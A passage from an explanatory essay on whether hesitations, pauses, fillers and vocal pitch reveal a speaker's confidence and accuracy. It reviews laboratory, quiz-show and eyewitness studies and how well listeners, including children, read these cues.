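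Other studies have also mostly failed to show that speakers hesitate on purpose. In 1969, Mansur Lalljee and Mark Cook warned some participants that their conversation partner tended to interrupt, and the partner then did so. These participants interrupted more, but they used no more fillers than people with a polite partner. Sharon Oviatt did find that people were more disfluent when instructing a partner than when recording instructions alone. However, Corley and Stewart pointed out that utterance length accounted for 77% of the variation in disfluency in one of Oviatt's studies, and that her comparison did not allow for length.

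Corley also supervised Finlayson's thesis, so the two judgements aren't wholly independent. But the newer study by Yılmaz and colleagues points the same way. Half the participants could see the listener and half could not, and the two groups did not differ in how often they were disfluent or how much they gestured. Earlier studies had found that people speak more fluently and gesture more when they can see the listener. With 25 people in each group, the new study is weak evidence that seeing the listener has no effect. Some speakers in the London–Lund corpus used more than 70 times as many fillers per 1,000 words as others, and differences that large could easily hide an effect of seeing the listener.

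The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Clark and Fox Tree have good evidence that people can leave fillers out, and that their habits vary with the occasion. Finlayson looked for signs that people put fillers in for the listener's benefit and found none. Both can be true, because being able to suppress a filler doesn't make it a word. People can suppress coughs too.

### Forgetting on purpose, or nearly

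Some displays of doubt depend on who is listening. In *Forgetfulness as an Interactive Resource* (1987), the anthropologist Charles Goodwin analysed a videotaped picnic in the American Midwest. Mike is telling the others at the table about a man he saw on Johnny Carson's late-night show. He breaks off mid-word, turns to his wife Phyllis, asks "What was that guy's name", and without a pause suggests the right name, "Blake?", with rising intonation.

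Goodwin argues that Mike's question, besides filling a gap in his memory, let him address Phyllis. She already knew about the programme, so she had no real part as a listener, and she had just begun talking to somebody else about another subject. A speaker who claims to know everything about a story can tell it only to people who don't know it, but by becoming unsure for a moment, Mike could ask someone who did. The broken-off word and the stress on "What" were also good ways to get her attention while she was looking elsewhere.

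It didn't work very well. Phyllis ignored the question, and the couple hosting the picnic tried to find the name instead, suggesting first Robert Reed and then Rex Reed. Mike had given the right name himself at the start, but he had to overrule them before he could go on with the story.

Goodwin gives similar examples from other conversations. A woman describing how she had her ears pierced turns to somebody who was there and says "six weeks or something?", and she is also right. Where speakers look also matters. Someone who asks "what was her name?" while gazing into the middle distance is usually talking to themselves, and listeners stay quiet and let them try to remember, but someone who asks it while looking at another person is asking for help.

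Goodwin thinks that real difficulty in finding a word and the social use of that difficulty are closely linked, and he doesn't claim that Mike was pretending. No videotape could show how easily the name came to Mike, and a few well-chosen scenes can't show how often people use difficulty this way. But the scenes do suggest that the answer to the dispute over intention differs from cue to cue. Goodwin's speakers used questions, rising intonation and a turn of the head, and they aimed all three at a particular person. Finlayson's participants mostly paused, and they did so in much the same way whoever was listening, or when no one was.

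### What a speaker can hold back

The two views give a listener different reasons to trust a hesitation. If an "um" is a side effect of a difficult search, speakers cannot easily avoid it, so it has some of the reliability of an index, though other trouble in planning produces the same sound. If speakers instead choose "um" as a word to keep others informed, it is only as reliable as their willingness to inform, and a fluent answer from somebody who would rather not admit to a problem proves little.

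Most of the evidence suggests that fillers are side effects that people can learn to withhold. That makes them less trustworthy than a real index, though withholding the sound doesn't remove the delay. When the Columbia lecturers cut down on fillers, they paused more. Finlayson describes an experiment by Gerald Siegel and colleagues that penalized fillers and repetitions but not silent pauses. Participants said afterwards that they had chosen to pause when they were unsure.

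A listener who wants to know whether a speaker had to search should therefore give more weight to the length of the delay than to whether the speaker filled it. But speakers can disguise a delay by starting to talk before they have an answer, much as Burton did with "um" and "well", although he gave himself away by apologising.

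## Do the cues track being right, or only feeling sure?

A listener can learn from a long delay that the speaker had to search for an answer, but not whether he found the right one. Suppose a witness saw a man in a blue jacket but remembers it as green. The memory comes to mind easily, so he says "green" at once, with falling pitch, and says he is certain if asked. If the cues depend only on how sure he feels, they will mislead listeners whenever his confidence is misplaced. If they depend partly on the memory itself, they might reveal some errors that he can't detect.

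The Tilburg quiz can't settle this, because speakers were less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. Hesitation would therefore go with wrong answers even if it reflected only confidence. To separate correctness from confidence, researchers need to check whether right and wrong answers sound different when speakers are equally confident in them.

### A word on the screen for 16 milliseconds

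Goupil and Aucouturier (2021), in *Distinct signatures of subjective confidence and objective accuracy in speech prosody*, designed an experiment to separate being right from feeling sure. Forty people, mostly students, each sat alone at a computer. An invented two-syllable word such as "bazin" appeared for 16 milliseconds above or below the centre of the screen. A mask, which is a pattern that interferes with seeing the word, followed 16 to 116 milliseconds later, and the sooner it came, the less people saw. The screen then showed two similar words, such as "bazin" and "bizan". Participants said aloud the one they thought they had seen, then rated how clearly they had seen it and, from 1 to 4, how sure they were of their answer.

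Each person did this 256 times. After the team discarded recordings in which a coder couldn't make out the word, 9,033 remained. Since everyone said the same 16 words many times, Goupil and Aucouturier could compare each recording with the same person's other attempts at the same word. They measured how long each word lasted, and its pitch and loudness in each of 20 equal slices.

People's pitch rose and then fell when they were confident, but fell and then rose when they were doubtful, so doubtful words ended on the kind of rise Smith and Clark found in low-FOK answers. Average pitch was the same in both cases; only the shape of the pitch differed. Confident words were also slightly louder and longer, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.37, which psychologists usually consider small to medium.

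A regression then estimated how much confidence, accuracy and the timing of the mask each contributed to these cues when the other two were held constant. Word duration was related to confidence but not to accuracy. Loudness was related to accuracy, and confidence added nothing reliable. Pitch depended on both in the first half of the word, but only on confidence in the last quarter.

Right and wrong answers differed in pitch even when speakers rated them as equally certain. Among high-confidence answers, the right ones had a higher pitch than the wrong ones from about a quarter to halfway through the word, and low-confidence answers showed a similar difference. Goupil and Aucouturier think this is because the choice between the two words shapes the start of the utterance, while the speaker's assessment of that choice arrives in time to shape only the end. Brain recordings show a similar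 order, with signs of a decision appearing several hundred milliseconds before signs of confidence in it.

The result also bears on whether speakers display doubt for the benefit of listeners. The participants knew that the computer was recording them, but they had no audience, and the final rise still appeared. Finlayson's participants also said "uh" with no listener present.

### What a score of 60% is worth

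Goupil and Aucouturier then tested whether a program could tell right answers from wrong ones by sound alone. For each recording, the program found the five most similar recordings in pitch, the five most similar in loudness and the five most similar in length, then classed the answer as right or wrong according to the majority of those fifteen. Half the test recordings were right answers and half were wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

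| Speaker's confidence rating | Score for telling right from wrong |
|---|---|
| 4 (fully confident) | 60.2% |
| 3 | 54.6% |
| 2 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 53.2% |
| All ratings together | 54.5% |

The 60% in the paper's summary is therefore the best of four results. It is also the most interesting, because fully confident speakers have no doubts to report, yet their voices still contained some information. The program did about as well at telling confident speakers from doubtful ones, with 56.3% overall.

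An accuracy of 60% is of little use for judging a single answer. Suppose a speaker's fully confident answers are right 90% of the time, and the program correctly labels 60% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones. When it labels an answer "right", the chance that the answer is right rises from 90% to 93%. When it labels an answer "wrong", the chance falls to 86%, which is still too high for a sensible listener to reject the answer.

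Even a long series of answers may not show which of two speakers is more reliable. If both are always fully confident, but one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, the program would label 58% of the first speaker's answers as right and 52% of the second's. Telling them apart with reasonable certainty would take about 550 answers from each, so it would be quicker to look up a dozen of those answers.

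These calculations overstate how well a human listener could do. The program was trained and tested on recordings of the same 40 people, and each recording was measured against that speaker's usual way of saying that word. Someone who hears a stranger answer one question has no such baseline. The calculations also don't show whether people can hear these differences at all.

People who did better at the task, and people whose confidence ratings matched their accuracy more closely, showed a larger difference in intonation between their confident and doubtful answers and between their right and wrong ones. A listener would therefore get less warning of errors from the people who made more of them or were worse at judging their own accuracy.

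### Faces and Lithuanian words

*The sound of accurate recognition memory decisions* (2025), published in *Psychonomic Bulletin and Review*, tested memory for faces rather than the ability to pick out a barely seen word. People studied faces and, tens of minutes later, tried to pick them out from among others by saying "Number one", "Number two" and so on. They began correct answers sooner than wrong ones and spoke them faster, louder and at a higher pitch. Choices between two faces differed from harder choices among four in the same four ways.

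Using the same opening word for every reply was sensible, because recording equipment detects some first sounds later than others, which can distort measured response times. In *Assessing recognition memory using confidence ratings and response times*, participants said "pess" and "po" instead of "yes" and "no" for the same reason.

In the face study, pitch and loudness didn't improve predictions of accuracy beyond what speech rate and onset time provided. But speech rate and onset time predicted accuracy even after the researchers accounted for people's stated confidence. If that holds up, a listener who asks "How sure are you?" can still learn something about whether the answer is right from how long it took.

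In *Cognitive and metacognitive markers of memory retrieval performance in speech prosody* (2026), Wilschut, Sense and van Rijn, a team in Groningen, tested recall, which is closer to ordinary question answering. Forty students, mostly Dutch and German, learned the English meanings of 35 Lithuanian words. When a Lithuanian word appeared on the screen, the student said the translation into a headset, then moved a slider between "uncertain" and "certain" before learning whether the answer was right. This produced 5,186 usable recordings. The correlations were as follows.

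| Feature | Correlation with being right | Correlation with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.39 | – |
| Starting sooner | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Louder voice | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Slower articulation | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Pitch falling towards the end | 0.04 | 0.12 |

As in the experiment with flashed words, loudness was more closely related to accuracy, while pitch and speaking pace were more closely related to confidence. Wilschut and colleagues compared three statistical models of the data. In the first, all three vocal features reflected memory strength. In the second, they all reflected confidence. In the third, which fitted best, loudness reflected memory strength while pitch and pace reflected confidence. *The Sound of Recall*, an earlier conference talk by Wilschut on two experiments with more than 10,000 utterances, reported the same division.

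The team doubts that its account of the timing is complete. It found that differences in loudness came early in the word and differences in pitch came late, which would make sense if speakers retrieve first and evaluate afterwards. But English words tend to be stressed near the beginning, where loudness varies most, and speakers tend to put questioning or final-sounding pitch movements at the end. The order may therefore partly reflect how people pronounce English.

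The team also says that the vocal features are probably too weak to notice in a single utterance. Loudness, with a correlation of 0.12, accounts for between 1% and 2% of the variation in whether answers are right. Starting sooner predicted accuracy much better, almost as well as the students' own ratings did. Speed and stated confidence were only weakly related, so a listener who used both would do better than one who used only one. Based on the three correlations in the table, the two together should correlate at about 0.50 with being right.

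### Does the voice know more than the speaker?

All three experiments seem to show that some features of speech contain information about accuracy that the speaker's confidence lacks. Goupil and Aucouturier describe this as the voice reflecting accuracy beyond what the speaker is aware of. A more mundane explanation is that confidence ratings are crude. Someone who presses 4 both when certain and when nearly certain may well sound different in the two cases, and will be right more often when certain. Voice would then predict accuracy among answers with the same rating only because it reflects confidence more finely than a four-point scale can.

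Continuous scales don't remove the problem. Wilschut and colleagues used a slider and still found a correlation of 0.39 between confidence and accuracy, which they consider low. They suspect that people who must rate every answer start to do it without much thought. Noisier ratings leave more room for other measures to improve on them.

A listener can use the cue under either explanation, but the difference matters for the witness who remembers a green jacket. If his voice only reflects his confidence more precisely than he can state it, his sincere and complete certainty will sound like anyone else's. The experiment with flashed words is the best evidence that it might not, but the effect was small, and the four-point scale may have been too coarse to capture small differences in confidence.

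The experiments also gave conflicting results on what fast speech reveals. In one, people said "Number two" faster when it was correct, but in the other two they stretched out the words they were sure of. Wilschut and colleagues had predicted the opposite and suggest that single words leave no room for the hesitant pauses that slow down longer utterances. Goupil and Aucouturier point out that their participants were under time pressure, which tends to change how speed relates to accuracy. A listener who doesn't know which situation applies can't safely rely on the pace of the words. Nobody found that wrong answers started sooner.

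### The 10–12 second rule

A witness at a police line-up makes only one decision, so there are no others to compare it with. In 2002 the psychologists David Dunning and Scott Perretta proposed a simple rule for this situation. For each of four experiments in which people had tried to pick out a culprit, they tested every possible cut-off time to find the one that best separated right identifications from wrong ones. All four cut-offs fell between 10 and 12 seconds, and 87% of the identifications made before the cut-off were right. Dunning and Perretta concluded that the boundary was probably the same for all kinds of faces and viewing conditions.

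They reasoned that a witness with a good memory recognises the face automatically, while a witness with a poor one compares the faces and deliberates. If automatic recognition takes about the same time for everyone, a fixed time boundary is plausible.

Weber and colleagues tested the rule in 2004 on data from other experiments and found that it didn't hold. The best cut-off ranged from 5 seconds in one experiment to 29 in another, and often it didn't separate right identifications from wrong ones very well. To find out why, Neil Brewer and colleagues varied how long witnesses waited before the line-up and how many faces it contained (*Eyewitness identification accuracy and response latency*, 2006). The best cut-off moved with how quickly people were responding overall, and identifications made before it were much less accurate than Dunning and Perretta had reported. Sauer, Brewer and Wells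 found no support for the rule in sequential line-ups either, where witnesses see one face at a time (*Is There a Magical Time Boundary for Diagnosing Eyewitness Identification Accuracy*, 2008).

The method probably made the rule look better than it was, because a cut-off chosen to best separate right answers from wrong ones in one set of data will usually do worse with new witnesses. That doesn't explain why four separate samples agreed on 10 to 12 seconds, but four is a small number and the range found later was wide.

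The weaker claim, that accurate identifications tend to be faster than inaccurate ones, still holds, and Brewer and colleagues also accept it. Seale-Carlisle and colleagues call confidence and response time strong indicators of accuracy, but only if somebody records them at the first line-up. A police officer can therefore treat a quick identification as a reason to believe a witness, but can't tell whether it was quick without knowing how long people usually take with that line-up.

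### What witnesses say

Most testimony consists of descriptions, which give a witness many chances to hesitate. In *Retrieval Effort Cues Predict Eyewitness Accuracy* (Lindholm, Jönsson and Liuzza, 2018), people watched a film of a staged crime and then answered an interviewer's questions about it. The researchers split the interviews into individual claims, such as the colour of a hat, and checked each one against the film. Wrong claims contained more delays, fillers and hedges than right ones. Witnesses were also more confident in their right claims, but once the researchers accounted for these signs of effort, confidence no longer helped predict accuracy.

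That was a striking result, because it implied that a transcript with the pauses marked would be worth more than asking the witness. Gustafsson, Lindholm and Jönsson (2019), in *Predicting Accuracy in Eyewitness Testimonies With Memory Retrieval Effort and Confidence*, repeated the study with 22 students and a one-minute film of a stabbing at a bus stop. They analysed 478 claims for which they had confidence ratings. (The paper gives 275 right and 103 wrong, which doesn't add up. The number of right claims must be 375, since that figure also reproduces the fit of the paper's basic model.)

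The researchers measured time both as response latency in seconds and as delays, which they defined as pauses of more than two seconds before or during a claim. The odds that a claim was right fell by about 19% with each extra second of latency and by about 62% with each delay. When they put each measure into a separate model with hedges, fillers and confidence, the model with delays fitted much better. They think witnesses often go on remembering while they talk, as Burton did when somebody asked about his pay, so a pause in the middle of a sentence is as informative as one before it.

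This time stated confidence did help tell right claims from wrong ones beyond what the effort cues showed, but fillers did not help. Filler words such as "well" were only slightly more common in wrong claims, and sounds such as "uh" did not differ reliably between right and wrong claims.

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues then ran a much larger study, *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* (2022). Fifty-six witnesses watched a film of an assault and gave interviews straight away and two weeks later. Of the 5,918 claims analysed, 4,397 were right. Hedges and delays were again associated with errors. But "uh" and similar sounds were slightly more common in right claims than in wrong ones, the opposite of what Smith and Clark had found.

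The reversal makes sense because Smith and Clark's students gave one-word answers, but a witness describing an assault also uses fillers when putting sentences together and keeping their turn to speak. The 2022 analysis included these free accounts as well as answers to direct questions, while the 2019 analysis used only the answers. Fillers in connected speech seem almost worthless as a sign of error, as do false starts and drawn-out words, which were equally common in right and wrong claims.

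Hedges and delays were better predictors of whether a claim was right, though stated confidence was the best. In a model that included all the useful cues, one hedge lowered the odds that a claim was right by 29%, and one delay lowered them by 16%. Starting from the overall rate of 74% right, a single "I think" lowers the chance that a claim is right to about 67%, and a single long pause lowers it to about 71%. An increase of one standard deviation in stated confidence, roughly 23 points on a scale from 0 to 100, raises it to about 84%.

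The researchers also estimated that the effort cues accounted for all of the link between accuracy and confidence in the 2018 study, 57% of it in 2019 and 23% in 2022. The studies differ in several ways, but it would be unwise to keep the 2018 study's conclusion that signs of effort make a witness's confidence redundant.

Witnesses hedged and delayed less at the second interview than at the first, but they gave about four fewer correct details on average in reply to direct questions. Fluency can therefore improve while memory gets slightly worse, so a listener can't reliably judge changes in a witness's memory by comparing their hesitations two weeks apart.

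Half the witnesses wrote down what they remembered four times between the interviews. This raised their confidence in their wrong claims by 6.5 points, but not in their right ones. Hedges and delays still distinguished right claims from wrong ones afterwards, and the study found no sign that rehearsal had weakened the difference. This is some evidence that hesitation can still indicate accuracy when confidence has become less reliable, although rehearsal had smaller effects than the researchers expected and they could have missed a modest weakening.

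### The sound of testimony

Gustafsson, Laukka and colleagues (2025), in *Vocal cues to eyewitness accuracy are detected by listeners*, analysed the sound of 3,344 claims from the first interviews of 51 of these 56 witnesses. The witnesses spoke correct claims faster, louder and with shorter pauses than incorrect ones. An earlier study of 1,884 claims had also found a higher pitch in correct claims, but here the difference in pitch was effectively zero.

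Claims in which the witness was 100% confident differed from less confident claims in almost the same ways that correct claims differed from incorrect ones. Loudness had seemed to separate accuracy from confidence in the laboratory, but here it correlated with stated confidence at 0.20, compared with 0.06 in the Groningen experiment, and its statistical link was stronger with confidence than with accuracy. Gustafsson and Laukka's team attributes the overlap to how easily a strong memory comes to mind, much as Koriat would.

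So the pattern in which loudness tracks being right and pitch tracks feeling sure may hold only for people who say single words into a microphone, where little else affects loudness. A witness also gets louder to emphasise something, or to be heard over noise such as the roadworks outside during some of these interviews.

### Wrong answers on *Jeopardy!*

The sociologist Thomas Linneman coded the intonation of 5,500 responses by 300 contestants in 100 episodes of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, according to the University of Texas at Austin. Contestants must phrase their responses as questions ("What is hockey?"), but everyone on the show treats them as statements, so Linneman counted a rise at the end as "uptalk", rising intonation on a statement. He found it in 37% of responses, according to his abstract, reprinted in Mungowitz End's *Uptalk* (2012).

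Rising intonation (uptalk) was most common on wrong answers. Men used it on only 27% of their right answers and far more often on wrong ones. Women used it nearly twice as often as men overall, and Diversity Journal reports that they too used it most when they were wrong. The Society Pages' *Men and Women Use Uptalk Differently* (2013) concludes that uptalk "signals something completely different" in men, which goes too far if both sexes use it more when they are wrong. The main difference is that women also use it often when they are right.

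Because of that difference, a listener who learned to interpret rising intonation from men would doubt many women who had answered correctly. The more often people's pitch rises on right answers, the less reliably a rise indicates a wrong one.

According to The Society Pages, men were also more likely to use rising intonation when dealing with a woman contestant, which has no obvious connection with what they knew. Linneman sees rising intonation as one way people act out gender in conversation, and the gap between men and women remained after he accounted for accuracy.

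Nobody asked the contestants how sure they were, so the rise in pitch on wrong answers could come entirely from doubt. The laboratory evidence suggests that it does. In the experiment with flashed words, pitch at the end of the word followed confidence alone, and in Groningen its link with accuracy was the weakest of all. A contestant who is wrong but certain presumably sounds much like one who is right.

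### Which cue is strongest?

The studies report their results in different units, but most results convert roughly to an AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The conversions below assume that scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves with the same spread. For Groningen, they also assume that between half and four fifths of the answers were right.

| Study | What the listener goes by | Approximate AUROC |
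|---|---|---|
| Wilschut and colleagues, word learning | Stated confidence | 0.73–0.77 |
| | Response latency | 0.71–0.76 |
| | Loudness | 0.57–0.58 |
| | Pace of articulation | 0.56–0.58 |
| | Pitch towards the end | 0.52–0.53 |
| Gustafsson and colleagues, witness interviews of 2022 | Stated confidence | 0.69 |
| | Hedges and delays together | 0.62 |
| Goupil and Aucouturier, flashed words | Pitch, loudness and length together | 0.55 |
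| | The same, fully confident answers only | 0.60 |

Stated confidence tracks accuracy best wherever researchers collected it. Response time is a close second when every answer is a single word and the question has a clear end, which are the best conditions for it. In interviews, the equivalent of a slow response is a long pause, and hedges tracked accuracy better than pauses did. Fillers aren't in the table because the direction of their link to accuracy changed from one study to the next. Voice qualities are far behind the other cues, even though computers measured them more exactly than a listener could.

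Asking people how sure they are ranks first, and noticing how long they took to answer ranks second. But asking doesn't help with the witness who is certain about the green jacket, because he will say he is sure. Among answers given with that certainty, the best result so far is the 60% from the flashed words, and it required a computer that already had many recordings of the same voice.

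## Can listeners tell who knows?

A program with hundreds of recordings of the same voice can pick up faint differences between right and wrong answers, but people in conversation usually hear a reply once, often from someone they have just met, and must decide immediately how far to believe it. Psychologists use the term feeling of another's knowing (FOAK) for a listener's rating of how likely a speaker is to know the answer, based on how the speaker responds.

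Brennan and Williams repeated Smith and Clark's quiz, then played the recorded replies to listeners and asked them to rate how likely each speaker was to know the answer. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that came late or ended with rising intonation. They gave higher ratings to nonanswers that came late, so they thought a person who took a while to say "I don't know" was more likely to know than one who said it at once. The speakers' ratings of their own knowledge showed the same pattern for both answers and nonanswers.

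In natural replies, though, a speaker who starts late may also sound tired or choose vaguer words, and listeners could be responding to any of these. In their last experiment, Brennan and Williams edited the recordings so that the reply began after either one second or five. Listeners rated answers higher after the short delay and nonanswers higher after the long one. Since the experimenters set the delays themselves, the delay must have caused the difference.

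They also found that a pause containing "uh" or "um" lowered the ratings of answers more than a silent pause did, and raised the ratings of nonanswers more. One likely reason is that a silent speaker may not have heard the question or may be thinking about something else, whereas somebody who says "um" is evidently working on a reply. It is hard to say whether fillers deserve the extra weight, because the Tilburg team reported speakers' feeling of knowing (FOK) separately for delays and for fillers, but did not report how it differed between slow replies with and without a filler.

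### Sixty clips from the Dutch quiz

Swerts and colleagues gave the same kind of task to 120 Dutch students, none of whom had been a speaker in the quiz. The researchers chose clips of 30 answers and 30 nonanswers. In each set, 15 clips came from the top of a speaker's own FOK ratings and 15 from the bottom. Each clip contained the reply without the question. A third of the students watched the clips with sound, a third watched them without sound, and a third only heard them. For answers, the students rated how certain the speaker seemed, from 1 to 7. For nonanswers, they rated how likely the speaker was to recognise the right answer in a multiple-choice test.

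| Ratings by listeners | High-FOK clips | Low-FOK clips | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 4.43 | 2.90 | 1.53 |
| Sound only | 4.89 | 2.67 | 2.22 |
| Picture and sound | 5.05 | 2.37 | 2.69 |
| Answers, all groups | 5.23 | 2.61 | 2.62 |
| Nonanswers, all groups | 4.35 | 2.68 | 1.68 |

Students could tell the two kinds of clip apart from the picture alone, did better with sound alone, and did best with both. The gap with both was much smaller than the other two gaps added together, so picture and sound must partly convey the same information. Delay is an obvious candidate, because the team had not trimmed the silence at the start of the clips and concedes that people watching without sound could see that a speaker had not yet begun to talk. Some of the 1.53-point gap for the picture alone may therefore reflect delay rather than eyebrows or gaze.

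The gap for nonanswers is smaller, and Swerts and colleagues note that Brennan and Williams also found nonanswers harder to judge. To read them correctly, listeners have to treat hesitation as a sign that the speaker may know the answer, which may be less natural. The choice of clips probably contributed too. Each speaker gave only a few nonanswers, so the team had far fewer from which to pick extreme cases, and a speaker's most and least hopeful "I don't know" may have been quite similar.

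The camera showed only the speaker's head, so viewers could not see hand gestures. In *Assessing others' knowledge through their speech disfluencies and gestures*, Ozer, Eskenazi and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of gestures in two studies at Koç University. In the first, people watched videos of speakers giving directions, with and without disfluencies and with and without gestures. In the second, an actress kept the background, intonation and wording the same, and used either gestures that depict something or gestures that only beat time. In both studies, viewers rated disfluent speakers as less knowledgeable, and gestures made no difference to the ratings.

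Viewers may be missing a cue in gesture, because in the study by Yılmaz and colleagues the people who gestured more while thinking aloud were also more confident in their answers. Viewers may also be giving too much weight to disfluency. Giving directions takes connected speech, which speakers often have trouble planning, and in the large study of witness interviews "uh" and "um" were almost useless as signs of error. The problem is clearest in the second Koç study, because the actress presumably knew the route equally well in every version.

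### How far the Dutch result goes

Listeners in Tilburg did well on clips from the two ends of each speaker's confidence scale. Using the extremes is a sensible way to test whether listeners notice anything at all, but it makes the task easier than in conversation, where many replies come from people who are moderately sure.

The even split between high and low ratings also makes listeners look better at spotting unsure speakers. Suppose a listener correctly sorts 85% of sure replies and 85% of unsure ones. If half the replies are of each kind, 85% of those that sound unsure come from an unsure speaker. In the full quiz, speakers rated only about a quarter of the questions below 6. If those replies count as the unsure ones, the share drops to 65%. Replies with middling ratings are surely harder to sort, which would lower the share further.

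The published analysis tests whether the result would hold with other listeners, but not whether it would hold with other clips. With only 15 clips of each type, a few unusually expressive speakers could have widened the gap.

The biggest limitation is that students tried to match the speaker's confidence, and nobody checked their ratings against whether the answers were correct. Speakers in the quiz were fairly sure even of their wrong answers, so a listener who judged every speaker's confidence perfectly would have trusted many wrong answers a good deal.

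### Children as listeners

To compare children with adults, Krahmer and Swerts showed filmed answers, with sound, to 40 students and 40 children aged seven and eight. Half of each group judged adult speakers, and the other half judged speakers aged seven and eight. The clips again came from the extremes, and the team left out nonanswers because the child speakers had given too few with a high FOK. The children gave their ratings on a scale of five faces and the students on a seven-point scale. In the next table, both are converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

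| Speakers | Judges | High-FOK clips | Low-FOK clips | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | Adults | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Adults | Children | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| Children | Adults | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Children | Children | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.17 |

(In the paper, a separate table of the gaps has 0.19 and 0.26 the other way round, but the statistical tests fit the order given here.)

For adult judges, the gap was almost halved when the speakers were children. This fits the earlier finding that children's delays, fillers and facial expressions followed their feeling of knowing less closely than adults' did. Response time also becomes a better guide to confidence as children get older. *Choice latency as a cue for children's subjective confidence* (Koriat and Ackerman, 2010) found that slow answers to multiple-choice questions were more strongly linked to low confidence in fifth grade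 than in second. Krahmer and Swerts also report that some children searched for an answer for more than 30 seconds without showing that they were doing so, whereas adults rarely took more than 10 seconds and almost always showed that they were still searching.

The child judges rated sure and unsure speakers similarly whether the speaker was an adult or a child, so the limit seems to lie with the judges. They mostly missed the doubt, giving unsure adult speakers 0.47, close to the middle of the scale, while adult judges gave them 0.32. Krahmer and Swerts had expected children to do as well as adults, because earlier studies had found that four-year-olds can tell a certain speaker from an uncertain one. But the speakers in those studies put their certainty into words, and children seem to understand "I'm not sure" several years before they can learn much from a pause. The two groups of judges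 used different scales, which might explain part of the difference between them, but not why the speaker's age affected the adults' ratings so much more.

### Judging whether the answer is right

In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing*, Jameson, Nelson and colleagues (1993) had 106 people try to answer general knowledge questions, predict which of the missing answers they would recognise, and then take a multiple-choice test. For each person, an observer who had watched their attempts made the same predictions, and so did a judge who knew almost nothing about them. When compared with the test results, people's own predictions were the most accurate, followed by the observers' and then the judges'.

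So watching somebody fail to answer does help to predict what they know. Observers' predictions, like those people made about themselves, were related to whether the person had given a wrong answer or none, how long they took before giving none, and how plausible a wrong answer was. Plausibility has nothing to do with delivery. Someone who says that Annie M.G. Schmidt drew the pictures in *Jip en Janneke* clearly knows the book, whereas someone who suggests Rembrandt probably doesn't. But observers can only use this if they know something about the subject themselves.

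The observers were less accurate than the rememberers themselves, and that isn't a very high standard. Schacter's experiment with word pairs showed that people have only a moderate idea of what they will recognise.

The more recent *Comparing self- and hetero-metacognition in the absence of verbal communication* (Vuillaume, Martin and colleagues, 2020) quantified the comparison using the AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. It studied hetero-metacognition, meaning the judgement of another person's confidence rather than one's own. The analysis covered 48 women, who worked in pairs without talking. One woman heard two tones, pressed a key to say which was higher, and rated her confidence from 1 to 4 on a keypad that her partner couldn't see. The partner watched her, saw which key she pressed and guessed the rating. In one condition the partner also heard the tones, and in another she wore a soundproof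 headset. At the end, each woman watched a silent film of herself doing the task and guessed her own earlier ratings.

| Who judged | Heard the tones? | AUROC for right and wrong choices |
|---|---|---|
| The woman choosing, about her own choice | Yes | 0.60 |
| Her partner, watching | Yes | 0.59 |
| Her partner, watching | No | 0.53 |
| The woman herself, watching her own film | No | 0.53 |

In the first two rows, as Vuillaume and colleagues conclude, people judged someone else's confidence as accurately as their own. But a partner who hears both tones knows whether the choice was hard and has a fair idea whether the other woman got it right, so she hardly needs to read her behaviour. The third row is the relevant one for listening to strangers. There, a partner in a headset had only the other woman's behaviour to go by, and she did slightly better than chance. In the same condition, the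 women who were choosing reached 0.62 with their own ratings.

People who ask a question because they don't know the answer are in the same position as the partner in the headset, except that they hear a voice, and a reply in words carries more information than a key press. The task also left little to detect, since the women's own confidence reached only about 0.6. In the Groningen word-learning study, response latency alone reached between 0.71 and 0.76, so a listener who timed the replies could have done far better there.

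The partners in Vuillaume's study did use response time to judge confidence. It accounted for an estimated 49% of the link between one woman's confidence and the other's guess when the partner wore the headset, and 42% when she could hear. The estimate was only 29% when women judged films of themselves. They seem to have had some other way of recognising their own doubt, although it didn't make them more accurate.

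### Does it help to have done the task?

All of Vuillaume's observers had already done the task themselves. Two other experiments suggest that this experience matters, though neither is about response time.

In *Inferring subjective states through the observation of actions*, Patel, Fleming and Kilner (2012) asked people to decide which of two images contained an odd patch and to show their choice by moving a marble into one of two holes. They then rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Less confident people started later and moved the marble more slowly. Thirteen people who had done the task then watched 390 clips of two others doing it. Each clip began 300 milliseconds before the hand moved, so it didn't show how long the decision had taken.

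The observers' guesses followed the speed of the hand and were related to the confidence the two people had reported. The guesses separated right choices from wrong ones better than chance, but less well than the two people's own ratings did. The average of all 13 observers' guesses, corrected for some people rating higher than others, did better than any single observer.

Patel and colleagues think that observers compare what they see with how they would have moved. Observers who were slower than the people in the clips tended to rate them as more confident than themselves, and observers who were faster did the opposite. This was true of 11 of the 13 observers. A simpler possibility is that people treat fast movement as a sign of confidence, and most observers said afterwards that they had noticed differences in speed. A follow-up, *Linking differences in action perception with differences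 in action execution*, tested 69 people, some of them patients with movement disorders, and the confidence that all 69 attributed to the people in the clips varied with how fast they moved. Neither study included observers who had never done the task, so neither can show that doing it first is necessary.

A second paper by Koriat and Ackerman, *Metacognition and mindreading* (2010), did include that comparison, for study time. When people learn pairs of words at their own pace, they spend longest on the difficult pairs and remember those less well, so a long study time is a sign of poorer recall. In the study, 40 students in Haifa studied word pairs and estimated their chance of recalling each one. They also watched a film of another student studying and estimated her chances. The researchers had cut each study period in the film at random to either 5 or 10 seconds.

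Students who studied first rated their chance of recalling a pair at 75% if they had studied it quickly and 54% if they had studied it slowly, and they did recall fewer of the slow ones. Students who watched the film first hardly distinguished between pairs the other student had studied briefly (58%) and pairs she had studied at length (54%). Those who watched it after studying and rating their own pairs gave her 70% after short study periods and 53% after long ones.

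Interviews suggest why. Among the students who watched first and said they had used study time, nine thought longer study was a bad sign and six thought it was a good one. Among those who watched second, 14 out of 15 thought it was bad. Studying the pairs wasn't enough to teach students this. In another experiment, 25 students studied without estimating their own chances, and afterwards they too made little distinction between short and long study times.

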